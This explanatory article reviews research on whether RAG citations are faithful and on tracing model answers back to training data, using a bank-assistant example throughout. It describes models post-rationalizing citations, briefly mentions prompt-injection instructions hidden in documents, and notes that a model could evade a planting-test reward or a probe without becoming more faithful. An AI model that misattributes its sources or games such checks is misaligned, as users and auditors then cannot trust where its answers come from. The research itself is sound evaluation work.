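A correct citation doesn't show that the model relied on the document it cites. A model can answer from its weights and then look for a passage that supports its answer, and software that copies exact quotations can't prevent this. The bank's customer may not mind, since the fee schedule still supports the 2%, but the assistant may go on quoting 2% after the schedule changes.

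### What makes a citation faithful

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful if it meets three conditions:

- the document is one of those the system retrieved
- the document supports the statement
- the document had a causal effect on the statement

In their example, a system asked for the capital of Germany answers, "The capital of Germany is Berlin [1, 2]". Document 1 supports this, but Document 2 only praises Berlin's nightlife, so the second citation is wrong, and a reader can see that by opening the document.

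The citation to document 1 is correct, but the reader can't tell whether it is faithful, because the text would be the same either way. The citation is faithful if the model took the answer from document 1, and a post-rationalization if the model already had the answer in its weights and cited the document because it agreed with that answer. Wallat and colleagues think a faithful model that answers from memory should cite itself or leave the citation out.

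They propose checks that any faithful citation should pass, rather than a single test for the causal condition. If someone changes the relevant information in the cited document, the model should change its statement or arrive at it in another way. If someone adds irrelevant documents and the answer stays the same, the citations should also stay the same. Their experiment uses the second check.

### Planting an answer's words in another document

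Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer questions using retrieved documents. The questions came from Natural Questions, a set of real user questions with answers in Wikipedia. For each question, the model received five passages and wrote an answer with citations.

The researchers then took a cited statement from the answer, usually only two to four tokens long, such as "Emperor penguin". They appended it to a different document, where it had no factual context, and asked the question again. If the model now cited the altered document for that statement, they took this as a sign of post-rationalization. The rate depended on which document they altered:

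- 12% for a random document
- 55% for a document the model had cited for something else
- 57% for a document the model had judged relevant but had not cited

The paper's abstract summarises this as a lack of faithfulness in up to 57% of citations. That figure is the share of planted statements that received a citation in the setting where planting worked best, not the share of citations that are unfaithful in ordinary use.

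It also leaves out the 30% to 37% of cases in which the original statement did not reappear in the new answer. If the model never cited the altered document in those cases, the rate over all cases would be about 36% to 40%.

The prompt may also have contributed. Cohere's template has the model write its answer without citations and then write it again with them. This order could encourage the model to look for citations after it has produced the answer.

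### The same test with a control

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They gave it five passages per question and told it to end every sentence with exactly one citation. From each cited sentence they took the four consecutive words with the most characters, appended them to a passage the sentence had not cited, and ran the model again. They then found the sentence in the new answer that best matched the original and checked whether it cited the altered passage.

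One question was who plays the Joker in *Batman: The Dark Knight*. The model correctly named Heath Ledger and cited passage 1, from an article about him. Passage 4 summarized an episode of a Batman cartoon and mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. When Khan and Bhuyan added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of passage 4, the model gave the same answer but cited passage 4 instead, although passage 1 was still in the context.

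A raw count of such cases can mislead, because a model might have cited the altered passage anyway. Khan and Bhuyan therefore subtract a control rate:

attributable rate = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | words not planted)

If a model cites a passage in 14 of 100 cases with the planted words and in 3 of 100 without them, the planted words raise the citation rate by 11 percentage points.

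In their main version of the test, the control rate is zero by design. They plant the words only in passages that the original sentence did not cite. Taking the words away restores the original context exactly, and the program always picks the most probable token, so the model repeats its original answer. The attributable rates were:

| Question set | Sentences that cited the altered passage | Attributable rate |
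|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 52 of 371 | 14.0% |
| QAMPARI | 29 of 319 | 9.1% |
| HAGRID | 64 of 433 | 14.8% |
| RAGTruth | 25 of 864 | 2.9% |

The first three sets use Wikipedia passages and have a combined rate of about one sentence in eight. RAGTruth uses other web pages and has longer answers, and Khan and Bhuyan can't tell which difference explains its lower rate. A rate measured on one collection therefore doesn't reliably predict the rate on another, so the bank would need to run the test on its own fee schedules.

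### How the control reversed a result

The control made a large difference when the researchers planted the words in a passage that the answer already cited for another sentence. Suppose the bank's assistant writes one sentence about the 2% charge, citing the fee schedule, and another about notice periods, citing the mortgage terms. A tester adds the words about the charge to the mortgage terms and checks whether the new answer cites that document anywhere. It probably will, because the sentence about notice periods would cite it anyway.

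Khan and Bhuyan found raw rates of 79% to 90% with this way of counting. Without any planted words, the rate was 100%, because they had chosen only passages that the answer already cited. Planting sometimes changed the answer enough for the citation to disappear, so the attributable rate was negative:

| Question set | Cited anywhere, words planted | Cited anywhere, no words planted | Difference in points | Difference in points, matching sentence only |
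|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 84.1% | 100% | −15.9 | +13.0 |
| QAMPARI | 78.9% | 100% | −21.1 | +13.0 |
| HAGRID | 82.0% | 100% | −18.0 | +19.7 |
| RAGTruth | 89.6% | 100% | −10.4 | +10.6 |

The last column counts only citations attached to the sentence the researchers took the words from. Post-rationalization reappears under this stricter count, though only RAGTruth has enough questions for a reliable estimate.

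The 57% for Command R+ should change little with a control, because it comes from relevant documents the model had not cited, where the control rate should be zero or close to it. The 55% for documents already cited is closer to the problematic case, but Wallat and colleagues looked specifically for citations of the planted statement, which gives some protection. The control mainly shows that a high raw rate means little unless the reader knows how the researchers chose the documents and what they counted.

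One likely reason for the gap between 57% and 14.0% on the same set of questions is that Wallat and colleagues chose documents that Command R+ had identified as relevant, while Khan and Bhuyan used any retrieved passage that the sentence had not cited. The models, prompts and planted words also differed. The results for random documents are much closer, at 12% for Command R+ and 10.8% for the Qwen model.

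### What a moved citation proves

A citation that follows planted words shows that the model chooses its citations partly by matching words, but not where the answer came from. In the Heath Ledger case, the model could have taken the answer from passage 1 and then written the wrong passage number in the citation.

Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge a more charitable reading. The altered passage does contain the planted words, so a model that cites it could be following the instruction to answer from the passages. They have not checked by hand how often this reading fits.

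A citation that doesn't change when words are planted in another document doesn't prove faithfulness either. Suppose the bank's assistant recalls the 2% from memory, then reads every document carefully and cites the one that supports the figure. Words planted in a page about opening hours would not mislead it, so it would pass the test even though every citation was post-rationalized. The planting test therefore detects careless citing more reliably than it detects answers from memory.

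### Agents that learned to answer correctly

Khan and Bhuyan used the test to find out whether rewarding correct answers also makes citations more faithful. They compared the Qwen model with three search agents that other researchers had trained from it, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search. The training used reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which a program compares the final answer with a reference answer. R-Search's training also rewarded steps in its search.

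| Question set | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

None of the agents was detectably more faithful than the base model. R-Search had a higher rate on all four sets, but the difference was statistically significant only on RAGTruth, where it was 3.0 points. The RAGTruth difference was not significant when the researchers planted the words in random passages instead.

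The null result is unsurprising because the program that assigns the reward checks only the final answer. An agent that cites the wrong passage still gets full marks if its answer is correct, so the reward gives it no incentive to change how it cites.

The study had an 80% chance of detecting a shift of about 7 points, which on Natural Questions would mean cutting the rate from 14% to 7%. It could easily have missed a reduction to 10%, which would still have been a useful improvement.

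The results are also limited to four models that share one 7-billion-parameter base and answered in English from a single prompt. The researchers turned off the agents' own searches and gave every model the same five passages, which made the comparison fair but took the agents out of the setting they had trained for. Search-R1 replied "I don't know" to 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the base model, so the models were not always tested on the same questions. The study also can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning because it had no model trained on the same data without it.

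### Removing passages and measuring the change

The removal test addresses causation more directly. The program keeps the original reply fixed and calculates how much less likely it becomes without the passage, so the tester can measure the passage's effect even if removing it wouldn't change the model's answer.

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, turned this into a practical method. Removing sentences one at a time would require as many runs as there are sentences. ContextCite instead removes random sets of sentences, each sentence having an even chance of staying, and records the probability p of the original reply each time. It then fits the formula

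log(p/(1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here v is 1 if a sentence is present and 0 if it is missing, b is a constant, and w is the sentence's score. A high score means the reply becomes much less likely without the sentence. The fitting method pushes most scores to zero, because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences.

Suppose the assistant gives its reply about the 2% charge a probability of 95% with the relevant row of the schedule and 10% without it. The left side of the formula falls from 2.94 to −2.20, so the row scores about 5.1. If the probability falls only to 93%, the row scores about 0.4. The formula can also score part of a reply, so the bank could examine the charge separately from the explanation around it.

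In one example, a model answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences, and ContextCite needed only 32 runs to find the two sentences mainly responsible for the answer. Across three sets of tasks and two small models, it matched or beat alternatives such as adding up the model's attention to each sentence. It also ranked instructions that an attacker had hidden in a document as the strongest influence more than 95% of the time.

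Unlike a search for supporting passages, the method can also find a passage that misled the model, such as the wrong row of the fee schedule.

### Using removal as a reward

Running the model 32 times for every statement is expensive. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, use the same idea to train a model to choose better citations itself. For a statement r, a full context C and a set of cited sentences E, the reward is

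Reward = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C \ E)

C \ E means the context without the cited sentences. The first term is high if the cited sentences alone are enough for the model to make the statement. The second is low if the model is unlikely to make the statement without them. If the reply about the charge has a probability of 90% with only the cited row and 10% without it, the reward is log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2.

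The researchers sampled up to ten possible citations for each statement in a model's answer and kept the one with the highest reward. They then used preference training on 2,000 questions to make the model favour the improved citations. They started from a version of Llama 3.1 8B that could already cite individual sentences and had an average F1, which combines citation precision and recall, of 73.8 out of 100. Choosing among sampled citations alone raised the score to 77.5, training alone to 77.9, and both together to 79.1.

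The model also learned to cite more text, because citations with a high reward tended to be slightly longer. On one set of questions, citation precision fell from 77.9% before training to 62.9%. The researchers fixed this by adding random nearby sentences to the shorter citations in the training pairs, so that length no longer distinguished good citations from bad ones. Precision then rose to 82.3%.

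These scores measure whether the cited sentences support each statement, as judged by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. GPT-4o could not tell whether the model that wrote the statements had relied on those sentences. The results are good evidence that a causal reward can improve citation correctness, but they don't show how it affects faithfulness.

### When the model already knows the answer

Removing passages works well when the context is the model's only source. If two passages contain the 2% figure, ContextCite's random removals will sometimes take out both, and the reply will become less likely. But if the other copy is in the weights, deleting text from the context can't remove it.

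Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested how much this matters. They fine-tuned three models on a collection of cybersecurity texts and applied ContextCite and three similar methods to each model before and after fine-tuning. The context for each question mixed passages from that collection with passages from another. The rankings of the most influential passages changed considerably, with agreement between 0.34 and 0.56, where 1 means identical rankings.

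They also converted each method's scores into a verdict on whether a passage's information was already in the weights. The best verdicts were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This test is somewhat harsh, because the correct label depended on which collection a passage came from, and a model may still read a passage that it saw in training.

Whether a low score for such a passage is a mistake depends on what the score is meant to measure. If the assistant would have answered 2% without the schedule, the schedule made no difference to the answer, and a score near zero is a correct measure of that effect. But a low score doesn't show that the schedule is irrelevant or that the model ignored it. The assistant might have read the charge in the schedule even though it could have recalled the same figure from memory.

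Trinh and colleagues identify SelfCite's reward as vulnerable to this problem. Suppose the assistant gives the reply a probability of 90% with the schedule and 85% without it. Citing the schedule then earns log(0.9/0.85), or about 0.06, instead of 2.2. If the other documents are irrelevant, leaving out the citation earns about −0.06. The reward would still slightly favour citing the schedule, even though the assistant could answer almost as well from memory, so it would not teach the assistant to omit a citation when it hasn't relied on any document.

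### Telling context from memory inside the network

A model's internal activations may show which of two sources it is using, even when both contain the same fact. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) trained a probe to tell the two apart, which required examples in which the source was certain.

The researchers took names from Wikipedia passages and asked a model several questions to find out whether it could supply each name without the passage. They deleted the names it could supply, so that the model had to recall them, and left in the names it couldn't, so that the model had to read them. They then recorded the model's internal values as it completed a sentence with the name. This gave them 24,000 to 27,000 examples for each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

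The simplest successful probe calculates

p = 1/(1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

where p is the estimated probability that the model answered from memory, h is a weighted average of the internal values across the layers, and w and b are numbers set in training. The best probes reached a macro F1 of 0.96. Classifiers that saw only the text of the passages scored between 0.65 and 0.68, so the wording gave away part of the answer, but far from all of it.

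The probe also worked well on other sets of questions, but it was less reliable when the researchers used a passage that contained the correct answer in an unrelated context, much like the planted words in the citation tests. The simple probe's score fell to 0.724 and a more complex one's fell to 0.541, close to chance, so matching words can evidently mislead a probe as well as a model.

When the answer was available from both the model's memory and the passage, the probe attributed 87.1% of answers to the passage. If this is right, models usually use the passage even when they could have relied on memory, and a low removal score is weak evidence of post-rationalization. But nobody has independent labels for these cases, and Brink and colleagues trained the probe only on examples with one possible source, so its results on examples with two are an extrapolation.

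Using the right source also didn't guarantee a correct answer. An auditor can use the probe to learn that the assistant probably read the 2% in its context, but not which document the figure came from or whether the assistant chose the right row. Each model needs its own probe, a fine-tuned version often needs a new one, and a bank that rents a closed model can't use one.

### Can rewards like these make citations faithful?

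Unlike a reward based only on the finished text, a reward based on removing the schedule can distinguish an assistant that reads the schedule from one that recalls the charge, because it measures how each responds when the schedule is missing.

SelfCite uses this information only to choose between citations for a statement the model has already made. It doesn't reward the model for taking the statement from the document. *CTRL-RAG* (March 2026) has the broader aim of making models more faithful to the context they receive. It proposes reinforcement learning with a reward based on contrasting likelihoods.

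Khan and Bhuyan propose adding their planting test to the reward and penalising a model whenever its citation follows the planted words. They have not trained a model this way. Such training would probably discourage citing by word matching, but a model could avoid the penalty by answering from memory and then checking more carefully which document fits.

The closest results from 2026 concern written reasoning rather than citations. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) trains models with a reward for reasoning that lets another model predict how the answer would change if the question changed. On unfamiliar kinds of cue, a method that rewrote the reasoning scored 81%, compared with about 67% for reinforcement learning alone with the same reward. This suggests that such training can carry over to new cases and that the training method matters as well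 as the reward. The results don't show that citations would improve in the same way.

The probe could also supply a reward, but training might then change the internal values the probe reads without changing where the answers come from. A convincing demonstration would therefore train a model with one test and examine it with another. A developer could reward the bank's assistant for answers that depend on the schedule, then check it with planted words and a newly trained probe. The questions would have to include both charges the assistant could guess, such as 2%, and charges it could get only by reading the schedule, such as 1.73%.

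## Can an answer be traced to training data after the fact?

If the bank's assistant produced the 2% from its weights, the figure came from its training data, and removing passages from the context won't show where in that data. Two kinds of methods look for the source without changing the finished model. One searches the training text for words that match the answer. The other estimates how the answer would have changed if the developer had left a document out of training. Both can find relevant documents, but neither reliably identifies what caused the answer, and both need the training text, which most developers keep private.

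### Searching trillions of tokens

*OLMOTRACE* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that finds word-for-word matches between a model's reply and the model's entire training data. The Allen Institute for AI, a US research institute, runs it for its OLMo models, whose training data is public. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, the system searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens.

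Reading all of this for every reply would take far too long, so the developers index it in advance with a suffix array, which lists every position in the text in alphabetical order of the words that follow it. All the places where the text continues with "early-repayment charge" are next to each other in the list, and a program can find them in about 40 steps by repeatedly halving the list.

Suppose the reply includes "the early-repayment charge is 2% of the balance you repay". The program looks up everything from "the" to the end of the reply. The training data almost certainly doesn't contain that exact text, but the program finds where it would belong in the list. One of the two neighbouring entries must share the longest opening with that text, so a single lookup gives the longest match from that starting point. The program does this for every token in the reply at once, then drops any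 match that lies inside a longer one.

Most matches are common phrases, so the program keeps only the least likely ones, about one for every 20 tokens in the reply. It scores each match by multiplying its tokens' frequencies in the training data. Five tokens that each make up 1% of the text score 10⁻¹⁰, while three that each make up 0.001% score 10⁻¹⁵, so the program would keep the shorter match over the longer one.

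For each remaining match, it retrieves up to ten documents. It then uses BM25, a standard keyword-search formula, to rank the documents by how well they match the question and reply combined.

In a test on 98 conversations, finding the matches and documents took 4.46 seconds on average, without specialised AI chips. GPT-4o rated 63% of the top-ranked documents as relevant to the conversation.

### What a match shows

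In one example, an OLMo model wrote that the Space Needle in Seattle was built for the 1962 World's Fair. OLMoTrace found the same words in the training data, and a user could open the original web page to check the claim. But Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matching documents as causes of the reply, or as evidence or citations for it.

In the bank's case, for example, a page with the words "the early-repayment charge is 2%" might be about another lender. Even if it is about the right mortgage, the model may have learned the figure from other pages that worded it differently.

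A search for exact words can also miss the source. Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, tested OLMoTrace on code fragments in which they had replaced some recurring names with random strings, to imitate a model that copies code but renames the variables. They measured how high OLMoTrace ranked the original among 100,000 pieces of code. A source in first place scores 100%, one in second place 50% and one in third place 33%.

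They compared it with their own system, HybridSourceTracker, which uses a vector search to choose 100 candidates, then ranks them by how many short runs of characters they share with the fragment.

| Length of fragment | OLMoTrace | HybridSourceTracker |
|---|---|---|
| 7 tokens | 26.1% | 10.5% |
| 15 tokens | 31.4% | 35.0% |
| 30 tokens | 39.2% | 68.9% |
| 60 tokens | 44.3% | 89.6% |
| 480 tokens | 67.3% | 99.3% |

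OLMoTrace did better on the shortest fragments, which rarely contained a renamed variable. In longer fragments, each renamed variable split what would have been a long match into short pieces that also appeared in many other documents, so the true source was harder to identify.

The comparison slightly favours HybridSourceTracker, because its scores appear to come from a test in which the researchers ran the renaming procedure on only half of the fragments. This is unlikely to explain the 45-point gap, since heavier renaming lowered HybridSourceTracker's average score by only a few points in another test. The fragments came straight from the collection of code, so the results don't measure how often either system would find the source of code that a model had written.

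### Estimating a document's influence

Influence functions address causation more directly, by estimating from the finished model what retraining without a document would do to the answer. The method comes from statistics, and Koh and Liang brought it to neural networks in 2017. The standard formula is

I(z, z′) = ∇L(θ*, z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(θ*, z)

Here z is a training document, z′ is the answer under investigation, θ* is the trained weights and L is the loss. ∇L is the gradient, a list of how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. ᵀ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results.

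The Hessian, H, measures the curvature of the average training loss, or how quickly its gradient changes as the weights change. Where the curvature is high, removing one document barely shifts the weights, because moving them would sharply raise the loss on the rest of the training data. Multiplying by the inverse, H⁻¹, accounts for this. A positive score means that removing the document would make the answer less likely.

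Suppose a model has only two weights, and the gradient for the answer "2%" is (2, 1). The fee schedule has a gradient of (4, 0), and a page from a price-comparison website has a gradient of (0, 3). The curvature is 4 for the first weight and 1 for the second.

| Document | Score without curvature | Score with curvature |
|---|---|---|
| Fee schedule | 2 × 4 = 8 | 2 × 4 / 4 = 2 |
| Comparison page | 1 × 3 = 3 | 1 × 3 / 1 = 3 |

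The full formula ranks the comparison page first, but without the curvature, the fee schedule seems more influential. The estimated effect of removing a document is its score divided by the number of training documents. With 1,000 documents, removing the comparison page would raise the loss by about 0.003 and lower the probability of the answer from 88% to about 87.7%. Removing one document among billions would usually have a far smaller effect.

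### Approximations for large models

A model with 7 billion weights has a Hessian with 49 quintillion entries, far too many to store, let alone invert. Researchers therefore use approximations. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, compare three:

- GradSim ignores the curvature and compares the gradients directly, as in the middle column of the table above.
- TrackStar estimates the curvature from how the gradients vary together across documents.
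- K-FAC builds an approximate Hessian for each layer from two much smaller tables.

Methods like these have made the calculation possible for large models. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues applied influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters, compared with a previous record of 300 million.

The formula also rests on assumptions that usually don't hold for language models. It assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, but developers generally stop earlier. It considers one document at a time, but if a hundred pages give the same 2% charge, removing any one of them may change almost nothing, even if the model learned the figure from all of them together. Retraining also has random effects, which can be larger than the effect of a single document.

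### How reliable are the estimates?

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. They attributed this to approximation errors and uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had converged. More fundamentally, they argued that a change in a model's weights doesn't necessarily correspond to a change in its behaviour.

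Sindlinger and colleagues ran a more controlled test. They trained small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained them again without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact. If only the first model learned the pattern or fact, the removed sentences were evidently important for learning it. The researchers then checked how many of the ten sentences with the highest influence scores were among those removed.

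The results depended heavily on what the model had learned. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten contained the right pattern. For reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself", the figure was 30%, while a BM25 keyword search scored 100%, probably because words like "himself" are easy to match. For facts, the best result was 35% with one collection of text and 26% with Wikipedia. K-FAC was the most consistent method, TrackStar was best on facts, and GradSim was the weakest.

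Many of the other sentences were still related to the answer. For a question about the capital of France, a sentence might mention Paris but not France. With K-FAC and the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top sentences named only one of the two things the fact connected, and 19% named both. An auditor would mostly find sentences that don't state the fact, but the model may have learned from such indirect evidence.

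The retraining results support this. The Wikipedia model correctly answered questions on about 660 of the 3,221 facts the researchers considered. They then removed the sentences that named both parts of each fact, and many that named only one, and retrained the model. It still got about 400 of those 660 right. The questions were multiple-choice, and removing text also made the model less likely to choose some wrong options, so the 400 probably overstates how many of the facts the retrained model had learned. Even so, many answers didn't depend on any sentence that stated the fact.

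These were small models with a single architecture, each trained only once. The scores also came from comparing each correct sentence with an incorrect version, which an auditor who doesn't know the right answer can't do. For facts, leaving out this comparison made little difference.

Checking influence estimates against retraining takes a lot of computation, even at small scale. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, the check took about 5,700 hours of AI chip time.

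### A supporting document may not be the cause

OLMoTrace and influence functions serve different purposes. If OLMoTrace finds a document that states the 2% charge, that document can support the answer, which Worledge and colleagues call corroborative attribution. An influence function attempts to identify the training data that led the model to give the answer, which they call contributive attribution.

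*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) tested how well TrackStar, a gradient-based method, finds the training documents that influence an 8-billion-parameter model's answers and the documents that state the relevant fact. TrackStar beat earlier gradient-based methods at both. But BM25, a text search method that uses no information about the model, was still better at finding documents that state a fact. This is partly because TrackStar is imperfect and partly because documents can influence an answer about a fact without stating it. The two kinds of attribution agreed more closely as models improved, so the gap may narrow.

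A keyword search takes less compute than an influence function but does not reliably substitute for one. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven base models with up to 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned for five tasks. It used one method's scores to predict which of two training documents another method would rank higher, a test where guessing would be right half the time. Predictions were consistently right more than 75% of the time only between methods of the same kind, such as two that use gradients. Between keyword and gradient methods, they were right no more than 65% of the time.

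Because the methods disagree, a list of matching documents is a poor substitute for an estimate of influence, though the disagreement doesn't show which method is right. If the bank wants to correct a wrong charge at its source, deleting every page that matches the assistant's words may leave the more influential pages in place.

### Finding the right document among convincing distractors

An auditor often just wants a short list of documents to read. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) tested how well different methods can produce such a list when the answer has a known source. They had language models write 3,537 encyclopedia-style articles about invented people, places, events and other subjects. They then continued pretraining nine open-weight models on these articles and variants of them, and asked questions that were not in the training text.

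The test collection included "anti-documents", which kept an article's topic, name and style but deleted or changed the facts needed to answer the questions. In the bank example, the equivalent would be a copy of the fee schedule with the charge missing. A method that matches only by topic would rank that copy highly, although it doesn't support the answer.

The researchers also disguised the questions in four ways. They replaced words with unrelated ones, put the question inside a role-play, surrounded it with irrelevant text, or asked it indirectly. Their main method, ScoringModel, is a small network that learns to match replies with their sources. It can use the language model's internal activity as well as the text. For each reply r, training minimises

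−log [exp s(r, D⁺) / (exp s(r, D⁺) + Σ exp s(r, D⁻))]

where s is the score for a document, D⁺ is a true source and D⁻ is a distractor. The fraction is a softmax probability, so the network learns to score the true source above the distractors. If the true source scores 3 and two distractors score 2 and 1, the fraction is about 67%. The researchers trained ScoringModel on 80% of the articles and tested it on the other 20%.

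The table shows Recall@10, the share of replies for which a valid source was among the top ten documents, averaged over the nine models. The middle column uses the best of eleven existing search methods for each model and type of question.

| Question | Best existing search | ScoringModel |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7% | 77.2% |
| Words replaced | 39.1% | 44.4% |
| Role-play | 42.9% | 62.5% |
| Irrelevant text added | 36.7% | 59.2% |
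| Indirect | 12.0% | 17.7% |

On the disguised questions, ScoringModel improved Recall@10 by 13.2 percentage points on average, from about 33% to 46%. The gain is substantial, especially since the comparison allowed a different search method for each case. But ScoringModel was trained on thousands of replies whose sources were known, all from the same artificial collection. An auditor would first have to create similar examples for the real training data, then search billions of documents instead of a few thousand articles and their variants.

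Even in this favourable setting, more than 80% of indirect questions had no valid source in the top ten. Li and colleagues caution that a high rank is evidence that a document supports the answer but doesn't prove that the document caused it. As with BioCite's fictitious people, the invented facts make a causal link more plausible than usual, but the researchers didn't test for one by retraining the models without the source.

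### Was a dataset used at all?

Rather than trace a particular answer, the bank may want to know whether another company fine-tuned a model on the bank's customer-service replies. Tests for this can work through an ordinary chat interface.

Document owners can hide markers in their text before anyone else can use it. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (Li, Eichler and colleagues, 2026) describes markers made of invisible characters inserted between the words. Each marker consists of a cue and a reply. To test a model, the owner sends it text containing the cue and checks whether the model produces the invisible reply.

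The owner also tests markers that were drawn at random but never used. If the documents were not in the training data, the real marker would have at most a 1% chance of ranking first out of 100. In experiments that usually had 40 marked documents among 1,000, the test detected 96.7% of the markers and gave no false alarms. However, it has only been shown to work for fine-tuning, and a trainer who knows about the markers can easily remove them.

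An owner who planted no markers can look for statistical traces. A common method, membership inference, tests whether a model finds a text unusually predictable. In *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on real medical conversations, but the test wrongly pointed to a set of synthetic conversations written by ChatGPT. The synthetic text was simpler and therefore more predictable, whether or not the model had seen it.

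Their alternative samples many outputs from the model and compares their meaning and wording with the owner's data. Distinctive words from the medical conversations survived even when the trainer had paraphrased the data or passed the knowledge through a second model, and the researchers report that their test remained reliable in these cases. The test depends on a fair comparison with independent data, however, because two banks that follow the same regulations may well write similar replies.

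### Who can run these methods?

| Method | Text needed | Access to the model | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoTrace | Full training data | A reply is enough | A sorted index |
| Influence functions | Training data, or a large sample | Weights | Gradients for every document examined |
| ScoringModel | All candidate documents | Internal activity, in some versions | Replies with known sources |
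| Hidden markers | The owner's documents | Chat interface | Markers in place before training |
| Statistical traces | A sample of the owner's data | Chat interface | Comparable independent data |

Anyone can trace an OLMo model's replies because the Allen Institute has published both its training data and the tracing tool. Open weights alone are not enough. With a Llama model, an engineer could calculate the gradient for the bank's answer but, without Meta's training data, would have no documents to compare it with.

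A bank that rents a closed model would have to ask its supplier to run the search. The supplier could do this without publishing its data, since OLMoTrace works for any model whose operator has the full training text. But the bank could not confirm that the search covered all the training data, and an empty result could mean that the supplier had left something out of the index. A published summary of the data would not solve this, because the bank could not search it for a particular sentence.

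The bank does have one part of the training data, the example replies it used for fine-tuning. It can search these for "2%" in seconds, and if the figure appears in several hundred of them, they are a likely explanation. To test this, the bank could correct those examples, fine-tune the model again and see whether the assistant still quotes 2% when the schedule is missing. If the assistant still does, the figure probably comes from pretraining, and only someone with access to the supplier's data can trace it further.

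## Can a network be built so that its sources are visible in its computation?

Developers can build a network so that part of each prediction comes from something an auditor can read, such as a database record, a group of training examples or a named concept. As the model writes, the program can list what the readable part contributed, which avoids some of the guesswork of tracing a finished model's answer. But much of the computation in current designs remains unreadable, and the labels on the readable part can be misleading.

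### Mixing in stored examples

The idea goes back to the nearest-neighbour language model, which Khandelwal and colleagues introduced in 2020. Besides the network, it has a store of examples, each consisting of a context from a collection of text and the token that came next. A vector search, using the network's own internal values, finds the stored contexts most similar to the current one. The program then takes a weighted sum of two probabilities:

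p(y | x) = λ p_store(y | x) + (1 − λ) p_network(y | x)

Here x is the context, y is a possible next token and λ is the weight on the store. The store's probability for y is the share of neighbours that continued with y, and closer neighbours count for more.

Suppose λ is 0.25, the store gives "2" a probability of 0.8, and the network gives it 0.4. The combined probability is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.5. Of this, 0.2 comes from stored examples that an auditor can read, and 0.3 comes from the network's weights. If the bank deleted every stored example that continued with "2", the probability would fall only to 0.3, so the assistant could still quote 2%.

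The store is also expensive, because the program searches it for every token, including words like "the" that need no facts.

### Keeping facts in a database

A limited memory language model (LMLM) looks up specific facts in a database instead of memorising them. *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2025) introduced the design, which was first called "large memory". One of its examples is a sentence saying that Napoleon was born in Ajaccio in 1769. The network should learn that people have birthplaces, because this helps with many other sentences, but the town's name helps with very few.

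To build the database, an annotating model finds facts in the training text and turns each into a record with an entity, a relation and a value, such as (Napoleon, birthplace) → Ajaccio. It also inserts a lookup into the text. Training then minimises

L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), summed over all tokens except the looked-up values

Training teaches the model to write a query for the birthplace and to continue once it has the answer, but the loss never rewards it for predicting the looked-up value. When the finished model writes a query, the program finds the closest record and adds its value to the context, and the model continues. An auditor can read both the query and the record.

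Zhao and colleagues built 54.6 million records from about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia and trained models with 124 to 382 million parameters. They tested the models on writing biographies, scored with FActScore, which measures the share of claims that a trusted source supports and penalizes short answers. They also used T-REx, in which a model completes a short factual statement.

| Model | FActScore | T-REx, correct completions |
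|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, 382 million parameters | 14.0% | 52.0% |
| LMLM, 382 million parameters | 31.9% | 58.1% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 34.0% | 60.5% |

The first two models were trained on the same text, so the comparison is fair, and they scored about equally on tests of general language understanding. The LMLM also came close to a model 18 times its size. But around two-thirds of the claims in its biographies still lacked support, so a model with a database doesn't necessarily draw every statement from it.

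The LMLM was also not always better than retrieval added to a finished model. With 355 million parameters, it scored 23.9% on biographies, compared with 20.1% for the retrieval system, but on T-REx it scored 58.7%, compared with 75.8%. Whole passages probably gave the retrieval system information that the LMLM's short records left out.

### Does deleting the record delete the fact?

If the bank's assistant worked this way, an engineer could delete the record of the 2% charge and ask the same question again. This would be a better test of causation than removing a passage from an ordinary model's context, provided the weights held no second copy of the record.

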